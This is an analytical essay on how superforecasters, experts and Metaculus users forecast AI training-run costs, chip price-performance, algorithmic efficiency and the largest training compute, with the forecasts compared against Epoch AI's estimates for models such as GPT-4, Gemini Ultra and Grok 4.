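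That constraint was still a long way off. A 90-day run uses up about 8% of its hardware's value, so a run with an amortised hardware cost of $35 million requires about $440 million of hardware, and one costing $500 million requires about $6 billion. OpenAI was already using an estimated $800 million of hardware for GPT-4, and other companies could buy more.

### The arguments for higher spending

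Team 336, which made several of the arguments for low forecasts, also observed that wealthy companies were competing to develop and sell AI. This argument has held up better than any other on either side. Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI each trained a model that cost at least $79 million at rental prices. Competition raised costs and also made them harder for forecasters to see, because it led OpenAI to conceal the details of GPT-4.

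Team 343's median forecast for 2024 was low, at $25 million, but Hadshar notes that the team also gave a reason for higher forecasts. It expected more money to flow into development as AI created more value. Revenue later grew, but too late to explain the first large miss. OpenAI trained GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, and it began charging for ChatGPT only in February 2023. Cotra's 2020 version of the argument was closer to what happened. She thought excitement about the technology would let several companies reach training runs costing a few hundred million dollars while showing only promising research or modest commercial value.

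National projects have so far played no visible part. Team 337 imagined a public or international effort like the Manhattan Project or the Large Hadron Collider, perhaps driven by rivalry between the United States and China. Private companies carried out all the record runs in Epoch AI's cost estimates. BLOOM, whose developers had public money, was a far smaller run. A participant who forecast high spending in 2024 because she expected a government programme would have been more accurate than the median forecast, but for the wrong reason.

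### When OpenAI trained GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that same month. Forecasting was still open then, and ChatGPT was not released until 30 November.

"Finished training" probably refers to the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-4 afterwards, using data from ChatGPT that it could not have had in August. This later training matters little for the forecasts, because the first stage almost certainly used most of the compute.

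OpenAI began preparing for the GPT-4 training run around the spring of 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. In its March 2023 launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI said it had worked for two years with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, to design a supercomputer for its own needs, and had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first test of the system. TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks* reproduces the passage about the supercomputer.

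These dates matter to the usual defence of the forecasters, which one reader made in the comments on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. The reader called the forecasts low but not ridiculous, noting that participants made them before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's large investment of 2023 and before outsiders knew much about GPT-4. Another reader replied that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing, and that GPT-3 had then been widely regarded as a success.

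Hadshar is right that it was unclear in October 2022 how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4. But the boom after ChatGPT can't explain why the superforecasters' median for 2024 was too low, because a company had probably exceeded it before the boom began. Participants only needed to expect that OpenAI, with Microsoft's money and a successful model behind it, would train a much larger one, whether or not a popular product followed.

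OpenAI had to spread Microsoft's investment over several years of experiments and serving customers, so it was not the price of a single run. Even so, a tenth of $500 million in computing would have paid for a $50 million run. The same critic gave the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast for 2030 as $250 million, after a member of the Institute's staff had corrected an earlier figure. The typical superforecaster was therefore 95% confident that no run before 2031 would cost more than half of what the critic thought Microsoft had provided in computing in 2019.

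Lack of information also doesn't justify a narrow range. A forecaster who knows that companies hide their spending has reason to raise her 95th percentile, even if she keeps the same median. But the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast for 2024 was only twice their median.

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 shows that a higher forecast was possible. In 2020 she thought it quite likely that someone would complete a run costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-4 reached almost exactly that rental cost about eight months late. But she had also expected a $20 million run by the end of 2020, and no published run had come close by then. Participants who knew both predictions had some grounds to discount her 2025 figure. The boom is a better excuse for missing later runs such as Grok 4, although the forecasters' upper limits were very low even for those.

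### How the forecasts moved

The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters, and lowered them by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. A commenter on Piper's post who examined the tournament report's charts thought the experts' forecasts were too low even at the start and looked much worse by the end.

That judgement is sound for 2030, because Grok 4 has already cost far more than either group's final median forecast. For 2024, it depends on how cost is measured. Lowering their forecasts may have brought the experts closer to the outcome measured by amortised cost, but it took them further from the outcome measured by rental cost unless they had started well above the record.

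Persuasion may explain only part of the fall in the experts' median forecast. About half the experts dropped out of the tournament, and if those with higher forecasts left more often, the median would have fallen even if nobody changed their mind. Experts who did defer to the superforecasters had little reason to expect that doing so would make their forecasts more accurate. In its 2025 review, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally well overall.

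### Groupthink and other explanations

The reader who examined the charts took them as evidence of groupthink among superforecasters. In this reader's experience, superforecasters often deferred to one another, perhaps because deferring to people with good records is usually sensible in a forecasting tournament. They had opportunities to do so because they discussed each question in teams. The bonus for predicting other participants' forecasts also made them pay attention to the group's opinion, although it did not reward them for adopting it.

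Some of the evidence fits this charge poorly. The superforecasters moved slightly towards the experts, whereas a closed group would more likely have stayed where it was. The teams did not settle on one number, and Team 338 recorded open disagreement among its members. Different teams also made the same arguments. Two wrote that costs had flattened, and three wrote that data was scarce. Copying within a team can't explain this overlap, though ideas could have spread between teams once the organisers brought the groups together.

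Anchoring on published costs is a simpler explanation for the agreement. Participants who looked up the largest known run would have found the same few estimates, all at or below about $10 million. Multiplying that figure by three or four gives the superforecasters' median for 2024. On the separate question about chip prices, one team reported that most of its members had relied on the same outdated source. Participants could therefore make the same mistake without any pressure to conform. Groupthink may still have made the error harder to correct, because people who share a source are less likely to challenge it.

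Participants may also have misread the rule on secret runs. The tournament report lists, among the arguments for low forecasts, that the most expensive experiments might never become public. But secret runs counted under the rules, so this was a reason to forecast higher. Hadshar could not tell whether participants disagreed with Cotra about secret runs, overlooked them or were confused about the rule.

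A misreading could have led a participant to count only public runs and ignore the possibility that OpenAI had already trained a much larger model. But it can't explain much of the final error, because even the public runs, at rental prices, passed the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast.

The forecasters expected growth to slow sharply after 2024, which neither anchoring nor a misread rule explains. Another commenter on Piper's post suggested a more general cause, that experts are conservative because they don't appreciate how fast exponential growth can be. This fits the later forecasts better than the first one, in which the superforecasters allowed for growth of nearly 80% a year up to 2024. For the years after that, the rationales contain explicit reasons for a slowdown, including the expected plateau after 2030. Participants who accepted those reasons could have reached a low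 forecast for 2050 without deferring to anyone.

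## How cheap and how efficient computation would become

Half of the teams that Hadshar quotes on Question 46 expected cheaper chips or better algorithms to hold down the cost of training runs. Yet the superforecasters' median forecasts imply slower progress on both than the trends that the teams themselves cited. On those forecasts, the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, and the compute needed to match AlexNet would halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030.

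### From FLOP per dollar back to a price

Question 47 was about the lowest retail price of one GFLOPS, or a billion operations per second. Hadshar reports the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 as about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, converted from a price. Their low (5th-percentile) price converts to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and their high (95th-percentile) price to 3.6 × 10¹⁷.

Reversing the conversion turns these figures back into prices:

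price per GFLOPS = 10⁹ × working life in seconds × share of rated speed ÷ FLOP per dollar

Over three years at full speed, each GFLOPS of capacity performs about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. Dividing by 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives a price of 13.5 cents per GFLOPS. Cotra thought developers typically achieved about a third of the rated speed in 2020 and perhaps half by 2022. A chip running at those speeds does less work, so its price must be lower to deliver the same FLOP per dollar.

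| Share of rated speed over three years | 5th-percentile price | Median price | 95th-percentile price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3 cents | 13.5 cents | 26 cents |
| 50% | 3.2 cents | 6.8 cents | 13 cents |
| 33% | 2.1 cents | 4.5 cents | 8.8 cents |

A shorter working life would lower all these prices in proportion. If the hardware ran for two years at a third of its rated speed, the median price would be 3 cents.

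Chips on sale during the tournament were already cheaper than that. NVIDIA launched the RTX 3080, a graphics card for video games, in September 2020 at $699. It performs about 29.8 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so it cost 2.3 cents per GFLOPS. The RTX 4090, which went on sale in October 2022 at $1,599, cost 1.9 cents per GFLOPS. Adjusting to 2021 dollars changes either figure by less than a tenth.

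Question 47 asked for the lowest price up to each date, so its answer can never rise over time. If gaming cards count as widely used processors, the superforecasters' median for 2024 was already too high before forecasting closed. Predicting no change from the price of a new card in October 2022 would have been more accurate.

How far the outcome fell outside the superforecasters' range is less certain. If the conversion assumed full speed, even their 5th-percentile price was more than three times the RTX 4090's, but if it assumed a third of full speed, that price was only slightly higher than the card's.

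### Epoch AI's estimates

In 2023 Epoch AI put the best price-performance of any GPU at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That was six times the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 and nearly three times the upper end of their range. Hadshar therefore judged the forecast inaccurate more than a year before the closing date.

The sixfold gap may come partly from the conversion. Epoch AI's figure works out to 2.3 cents per GFLOPS if the hardware runs at full speed for three years. That is the same as the RTX 3080's price per GFLOPS, so the figure is probably based on close to full speed. If the converted forecast is based on a third of full speed, the gap is only twofold when both are compared at the same speed.

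Epoch AI estimated a yearly improvement of about a quarter for the best GPUs, or 0.1 orders of magnitude (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten). At that rate, the price of computation halves every three years. Starting from the 2023 level, a dollar would buy about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by early 2025, more than eight times the forecast. Cottier and colleagues used a faster rate in their 2024 study of training costs. The rate at which chips lose value in their study corresponds to an improvement of 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 38%, a year, which halves the price in a little over two years.

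The superforecasters' rate, a halving every 4.1 years, is slower than both of Epoch AI's. Their percentiles imply halving times of 2.6 to 7.5 years, a range that includes Epoch AI's older rate but not its newer one.

Even a halving time of 4.1 years overstates how fast the long-run forecast expected prices to fall, because the starting price was too high. Halving the price every 4.1 years for 26 years cuts it about 81-fold, which raises 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar to about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ by 2050. If the starting point were 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, prices would need to halve only every eight years to reach the same level. If Epoch AI's 2023 estimate is right, and using the same conversion, FLOP per dollar would reach the superforecasters' 2050 level in about 2034 at the trend of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, or in about 2031 at the newer rate.

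### Retail prices, bulk prices and number formats

The larger of Cotra's bulk discounts, threefold, would raise the superforecasters' median to 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, half of Epoch AI's estimate. But Question 47 was about the retail price, so the discount explains why the forecast differs from a developer's costs but doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

A chip's price also leaves out the server and network, which roughly double the cost. A developer who buys chips at half price and then pays for the rest of the system spends about the retail price of the chips alone.

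The number format has a larger effect. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or in 16 or 8 if the calculation tolerates more rounding, as AI training usually does. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and require moving less data, so a chip can process more of them per second. AI chips also have special circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers in the shorter formats.

NVIDIA's A100, at its 2020 price of $15,000, shows how much the price of computation depends on numerical precision. It performs 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, which works out to 77 cents per GFLOPS. With 16-bit numbers it reaches 312 trillion, and the price drops to 4.8 cents. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the price falls to 2.4 cents, although these operations use whole numbers and so aren't strictly floating-point.

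The headline wording of Question 47 does not specify a number format. If a panel accepted 16-bit arithmetic, it would find lower prices for most modern chips, and the forecast would look worse. It would reach the opposite verdict if it counted only AI chips doing 32-bit arithmetic, because the A100's 77 cents is far above every price in the table. But the question was about the cheapest widely used processor, and there is no obvious reason in it to exclude gaming cards.

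### Outdated prices and other reasons

Team 337 reported that five of its eight members started from the wrong current price of computation because they relied on an old Wikipedia article cited in the question description. The article had since been updated, but it still left out dedicated AI hardware such as NVIDIA's H100. As a result, these forecasters predicted future prices higher than those already on offer.

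The team thought this fully explained the wide differences between its members' 2024 forecasts, and concluded that its forecast was unreliable for every date and percentile. Team 344 also complained of "erroneous inputs". The rationales don't show how many members of other teams made the same mistake, but the group median suggests that many did.

Public forecasters had made a lower estimate four years earlier. In Metaculus' *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018), 47 forecasters predicted the lowest price of a thousand GFLOPS in 2018. Their median was 26.5, or about 2.7 cents per GFLOPS if the unit is dollars. The XPT median for 2024 was higher than that on every assumption considered here. Metaculus resolved its question as "Ambiguous".

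Old data explains the 2024 error better than it explains the slow decline forecast up to 2050. The slowest of the historical trends Team 336 listed was a tenfold improvement every ten years. At that rate costs halve every three years, which is still faster than the superforecasters' 4.1 years. The team also mentioned tenfold gains every eight or four years, rates the industry might return to.

Most of the teams' reasons for expecting slower progress concerned manufacturing. Moore's law, the long-running increase in the number of components on a chip, had been faltering, and three teams mentioned physical limits. Two teams thought that conflict over Taiwan could raise prices, and one of them thought that rebuilding the US chip industry would probably take decades. Team 339 suggested that designers might concentrate on memory instead of raw speed, as Apple had with its M1 processor. That could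 produce better computers without lowering the price of a GFLOPS.

Some arguments concerned extreme outcomes. Several teams mentioned optical or quantum computing, which might cut prices suddenly. Team 337 considered a catastrophe that forced people back to mechanical computing, but its members thought such events only about 5% likely, so they wanted them to affect the 95th percentile and not the median. None of these possibilities mattered for 2024, because the current price and a couple of years of ordinary improvement would have been enough to forecast that year.

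### The AlexNet yardstick

Question 48 used a measure from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. According to Cotra's description, which Hadshar quotes, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six leading image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and recorded the total FLOP used. EfficientNet-B0, the 2019 model, needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six models, the compute required halved about every 16 months.

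The superforecasters expected this pace to slow. Hadshar reports their forecasts as a rate of change between 2024 and 2030. A halving time of 1.6 years gives a further gain of about 13-fold over those six years, compared with about 23-fold for a halving time of 16 months.

The teams' calculations also indicate roughly what factor they expected for 2024. Team 340 extended OpenAI's trend from 2020 and reached 382 for the end of 2024 and 9,768 for the end of 2030:

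2024: 44 × 44^(4 ÷ 7) ≈ 44 × 8.7 ≈ 382

2030: 44 × 44^(10 ÷ 7) ≈ 44 × 222 ≈ 9,768

According to Hadshar, forecasts that extrapolated the trend were above the median, so the superforecasters' median for 2024 was probably between 44, the factor already achieved, and about 382. With the 1.6-year halving time, the median for 2030 would then be between about 600 and 5,100. Team 340's calculation was conservative, because extrapolating from the last measurement, in May 2019, roughly doubles the 2024 figure.

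Team 337 argued that such rapid gains usually slow to a more ordinary rate. Team 340 noted that researchers were concentrating on very large models, and that learning to classify images must require some minimum amount of computation. Team 341 suggested that people using the models might care more about accuracy than efficiency. Team 339 thought that progress might stop once image classifiers were good enough, but said it had no convincing way to choose between stagnation and continued exponential growth.

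Another argument was that large gains had already happened unnoticed. Team 341 found several recent models on an ImageNet leaderboard that were accurate and used far fewer operations than EfficientNet. But such leaderboards usually list the operations needed to run a finished model on one image, and a model that needs few operations to run can still take a great deal of computing to train.

### Whether Question 48 has an answer

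OpenAI kept a public table where other researchers could submit more efficient models. Team 341 checked it during the tournament and found no submissions. If the table still ends with EfficientNet and the judges rely on it, the answer for 2024 is 44, and any forecast above that was too high. That answer would only reflect the lack of new entries, since nobody would have measured whether training methods had improved.

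A panel could instead estimate the factor from general research on efficiency. According to Hadshar's comparison of XPT forecasts with Epoch AI's timelines model, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in December 2022 that computer vision algorithms improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which halves the compute needed about every nine months. Grace's 2013 study of six kinds of algorithm suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. The table below starts from the 44-fold gain in May 2019 and applies different rates up to the end of 2024.

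| Progress after May 2019 | Factor by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| No further recorded gain | 44 |
| Compute needed halves every 36 months | about 160 |
| Compute needed halves every 16 months | about 800 |
| Compute needed halves every 9 months | about 7,700 |

The highest figure is 175 times the lowest. The superforecasters' median was too high on the first row, possibly almost exactly right on the second, and too low on the last two. The Forecasting Research Institute reports no result for Question 47 or 48 in its 2025 summary of the tournament's accuracy.

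The forecast rate of improvement is easier to assess than the factor. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives a range of 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for superforecasters and 0.15 to 0.23 for all experts. Both ranges are well below Erdil and Besiroglu's 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75.

However, the forecasters' ranges understate their uncertainty, because the upper ends come from the growth between the 95th-percentile forecasts for 2024 and 2030. A forecaster who thought efficiency might jump before 2024 would have included that jump in her 2024 forecast, so it would not raise the growth rate after 2024. This is probably why the superforecasters' fastest implied halving time, 1.5 years, is so close to their median of 1.6 years.

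Evidence from image recognition may not carry over to the language models that now use most training compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which extrapolates trends to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, uses a single rate of progress for both language and vision algorithms. Hadshar tested an adjustment for slower progress on AI in general, which multiplied the superforecasters' halving time by 1.7, to about 2.7 years.

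The superforecasters probably underestimated progress in training methods, as they did with chip prices, but the evidence is much weaker. All the measurements describe progress up to 2022 at the latest, before the forecast period. Their estimates of the halving time differ by a factor of four, and most measure something other than the compute needed to match AlexNet. The evidence on chip prices is stronger because two gaming cards with known prices are enough to show that the median forecast was too high.

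## How large the largest training run would be

The superforecasters underestimated both how much developers would spend on a training run and how much computing a dollar would buy. Even so, multiplying their two forecasts for the end of 2024 gives a figure for training compute that is still about half that of the largest known run. Metaculus's forecasters predicted training compute directly, and their figures for 2025 were 8 to 17 times too low.

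### What Metaculus forecasters expected

Metaculus opened its question, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large* (2022), to forecasts on 12 October 2022, while XPT participants could still revise theirs. It covers five dates: 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Under the tournament's usual rules, the answer is the earliest credible figure from Our World in Data, and later revisions don't count. Metaculus' report on the tournament, *Forecasting Our World in Data* (2023), came out on 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT and six weeks before GPT-4.

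Nearly 20 Pro Forecasters took part in the tournament, all from the top 2% of Metaculus users by accuracy, and at least ten answered each question they received. The site's community had more than 2,000 forecasters, but an average of only 19 answered each public question. The report gives the unweighted median of the Pros' forecasts. For the public, it gives the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with better records.

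| Date | Pro Forecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

These four numbers come from a language model's summary of the report's tables, so they need checking against the report's text, but they are probably right or close to it. According to the text, forecasters expected training compute to double about every ten months for at least the next few years, and the medians imply doubling times of 11 months for the Pros and 10 for the public. The numbers also fit the largest published model at the time, Minerva, which took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Minerva was a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. Doubling its compute every ten months from its release in June 2022 gives about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2023 and 5 × 10²⁵ by the end of 2025. Each result lies between the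 Pros' median and the public's for that year.

Forecasters thought someone would probably release a model larger than Minerva in 2023. They expected OpenAI to release GPT-4 by the end of that year, although they had no public details of its training. The largest models had grown a great deal between 2020 and 2022, and forecasters expected the next one to be much larger again.

They saw no sign of the growth ending before 2025, but allowed for a major slowdown because scaling up by several more orders of magnitude might be difficult. They also considered much faster growth, in which AI systems improved themselves and trained ever larger successors. For later dates, they mentioned scarce data in some fields, more efficient use of compute and the laws of physics as factors. In the long run, they expected training compute to grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, with the change starting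 between 2025 and 2040.

### Epoch AI's record of the largest runs

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | about 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

The compute figures for PaLM and Llama 3.1-405B are the most reliable, because Google and Meta published the number of parameters and training tokens. The usual formula estimates training compute in FLOP as 6 × parameters × tokens. Google trained PaLM's 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta trained Llama's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

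The figure for GPT-4's training compute depends on unofficial reports about its hardware. At about $30,000 for each installed A100, the estimated $800 million of equipment comes to some 27,000 chips. If they ran for 90 days at 30% to 50% of their top 16-bit speed, they performed between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimate starts from similar reports, so this calculation isn't an independent check on it, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumed efficiency.

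The estimate for Gemini Ultra is even less reliable, because Google disclosed neither the model's size nor the amount of training data. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 as the two largest models in their data. They thought Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 were probably among the largest too, but had no estimates for either. Without Gemini Ultra, the record at the end of 2024 would be Llama 3.1-405B's, which is only a quarter lower.

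If xAI used ten times as much computing for Grok 3 as for Grok 2, as claimed, the total was about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two-thirds of the figure in the table. An estimate based on the hardware is similar. By September 2024, xAI's Colossus data centre had the computing power of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 90 days at 30% to 50% efficiency gives 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A longer run, or one that also used some of the chips xAI added over the winter, could have reached the figure in the table. By any of these estimates, Grok 3's training run was several times larger than any earlier run on record.

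Developers may also have completed large runs that they never announced. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) says that the public probably learns about the largest models of each period, but some time after the training run. If so, hidden runs affect the recorded dates of the largest runs more than their recorded sizes.

### How far off the direct forecasts were

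| Forecast | Compared with | Factor too low, Pros | Factor too low, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 17 | 7.6 |

The comparison for 2023 depends on whether Our World in Data had an estimate for Gemini Ultra when it first published a figure for the year. Google announced the model in December, so the first figure may have been GPT-4's. Even GPT-4 used three times as much compute as the Pros' median forecast, and OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training two months before Metaculus opened the question. The Pros knew that GPT-4 was coming, but like the XPT's participants, they seem to have started their forecasts from published models.

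The comparison is simpler for 2025 because Grok 3 and Grok 4 used similar amounts of training compute. Metaculus has displayed 5 × 10²⁶ as the headline value for this question, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, but that number may be a forecast for a later date rather than the answer for 2025. Even if Grok 4 used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, and Grok 3 used no more than that, the medians were about 9 and 4 times too low.

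Gemini Ultra passed the Pros' median forecast for 2025 two years early. If the Gemini estimate is wrong, Llama 3.1-405B was the first to pass it, about a year and a half early. Grok 3 was the first model to exceed the public's figure. The charts in Metaculus's report show the middle half of each forecast, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so half of all outcomes should fall outside that range even for a well-calibrated forecaster. But a 17-fold error is large when the same forecasters expected the largest training run to grow about 11-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

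The errors for both groups roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. A forecast of doubling every ten months implies growth of about 2.3 times a year, but Epoch AI measured growth of 4.6 times a year, a doubling every five and a half months. The forecasts for 2025 were therefore too low partly because they started too low and partly because they grew too slowly.

The Pros' forecasts were less accurate than the public's at both dates, despite the Pros' better records. This is only weak evidence of a difference between the groups, because each group was small and anyone who was too low for 2023 was likely to be too low for 2025. It does suggest that the Pros' skill on other subjects helped them little on this one.

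### The forecast implied by the XPT

The superforecasters' medians for the end of 2024 imply this much training compute:

$35 million × 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about a fifth more than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and half of what Google probably used for Gemini Ultra. It also fits well with the Metaculus forecasts. Interpolating halfway between the 2023 and 2025 forecasts on a logarithmic scale gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ for the Pros and 2.9 × 10²⁵ for the public at the end of 2024.

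Because this is a product of medians, it is only a rough guide. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

| Forecaster | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Implied compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| B | $35 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.75 × 10²⁵ |
| C | $70 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |

In this example, the median spending is $35 million and the median FLOP per dollar is 7 × 10¹⁷, which multiply to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But if each forecaster's spending is multiplied by their own FLOP per dollar, the median of the three results is 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much. The difference may be smaller for the real forecasts, but we can't calculate it without the individual answers.

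The range is even harder to reconstruct. Multiplying the two low ends gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the two high ends give about 10²⁶. If spending and hardware prices were independent, a forecaster would give much less than a 5% chance to an outcome above the second figure, because spending would usually have to be unexpectedly high and hardware unexpectedly cheap at the same time. Gemini Ultra is well inside this range. Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is more than four times the top of the range and 19 times the central figure. As with training cost, how accurate the forecast was for the end of 2024 depends on whether Grok 3 counts, since xAI may have finished training it in December or January.

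The implied forecast was surprisingly close to Gemini Ultra's training compute, within a factor of two. The superforecasters' spending forecast was 5.5 times too low at rental prices, and their FLOP per dollar was a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the best chips. Together, these errors should have made the implied forecast more than 30 times too low.

The explanation is that developers get much less computing for their money than the price of a bare chip suggests. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar is probably for chips running at close to full speed. If training achieves a third of that speed, and servers and networks double the cost, the figure falls to

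4.2 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 3 ÷ 2 = 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar,

exactly the superforecasters' median. Actual runs were close to this as well. Meta got about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for Llama 3.1-405B by amortised cost. At rental prices Google would have got only about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ for Gemini Ultra, so the superforecasters' figure was too high by that standard, and the error offset part of their mistake about spending. They were wrong about the retail price of chips, which was what Question 47 asked, but not far from what a dollar bought in a real training run.

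The experts' implied forecast was probably better. Multiplying their median spending forecast of $60 million by the superforecasters' figure for FLOP per dollar gives 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below Gemini Ultra's training compute. But this calculation combines forecasts from two groups, and the experts may have expected a different price for computing.

### The implied growth to 2050

The implied forecast did much worse on growth than on the level for 2024. At the superforecasters' medians, spending doubles every 8.4 years, which is 8.6% a year, and the price of computing halves every 4.1 years, so that a dollar buys 18% more each year. Together they give

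1.086 × 1.184 ≈ 1.29,

or training compute that grows by 29% a year from 2024 to 2050. Epoch AI's measured rate of 4.6 times a year is 360%.

Epoch AI's researchers model the size of the largest run as the product of the money invested in hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. Investment in hardware has grown about threefold a year, so better hardware and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5 in the run's annual growth.

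| | Spending | Computing per dollar, and longer runs | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024–2050 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| Epoch AI's measured trend | about 3 | about 1.5 | 4.6 |

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the two growth rates. This share is approximate because Epoch AI's spending figure here is the purchase price of the hardware, while the XPT question was about the cost of one run. A longer run costs more even on the same hardware.

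A Metaculus Pro who had looked into training compute found that computing per dollar had grown by a factor of about 1.35 a year between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a developer's training compute would have grown faster than the superforecasters' medians imply even if its budget had stayed flat. Even at the high ends of their ranges, with spending rising 11% a year and the price of computing halving every 2.6 years, training compute would grow by a factor of only about 1.45 a year.

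It was reasonable to forecast a long-run average well below the recent trend, since nobody should expect growth of 4.6 times a year to last until 2050. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the default inputs for Epoch AI's own timelines model have spending rising by 34% to 91% a year, far less than the recent threefold growth. But training runs reached the superforecasters' levels much sooner than they forecast. If their median for spending in 2030 was about $100 million, the implied compute for that year is 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which xAI passed with Grok 3 nearly six years early.

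The implied figure for 2050 is about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 34 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The largest training run would reach that size in late 2027 if compute kept growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok 4's level, or in 2030 if it only doubled each year.

### An older Metaculus question

Metaculus's 2021 question on the maximum compute ever used in training covers several dates. The site has shown three resolved values, in petaFLOP/s-days: 13,500 on the question's main page, and 31,700 and 321,000 in a list of results. Because a running maximum can't fall, the larger values should belong to the later dates, and their sizes suggest which models they refer to.

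| Resolved value (petaFLOP/s-days) | FLOP | Probable model | Probable period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,500 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA | Late 2021 or early 2022 |
| 31,700 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Minerva | Late 2022 or early 2023 |
| 321,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, on a slightly higher estimate than Epoch AI's | After March 2023 |

The match for Minerva is very close, but the match for GPT-4 is a guess. The value of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and well below its estimate for Gemini Ultra.

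One of the forecasts is also hard to score because Metaculus has displayed two different results for it, 13,500 and 321,000 petaFLOP/s-days. The median forecast was about 17,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with the middle half of the distribution between 7,700 and 37,300. That median was only about a quarter too high if the first result is correct, but too low by a factor of 19 if the second is.

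The first result is more plausible. GPT-3, the largest language model when the question opened, took about 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days to train, so the median was nearly five times GPT-3's compute. That is a natural forecast for a date about a year away, and Megatron-Turing NLG came close to the median. If the first result is correct, Metaculus users could predict the next step in training compute well when the largest runs were public, as they mostly were in 2021.

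Two other dates were still unresolved when the question closed to forecasts in March 2025. For these, Metaculus gives medians of 6.07 million and 71.9 million petaFLOP/s-days, or about 5.2 × 10²⁶ and 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The higher median must be for the last date, the end of 2030. Starting from Grok 4's compute, growth of about 1.6 times a year would reach that median, and 2.6 times a year would reach the upper quartile of roughly 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. So even after the release of Grok 3, most of these forecasters expected much slower growth than the trend Epoch AI had measured.

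### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the trend through 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model yet. Its next main release, GPT-5, came in August and probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, each model had used more training compute than the one before. OpenAI hasn't published compute figures for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so Epoch AI's comparison is an inference.

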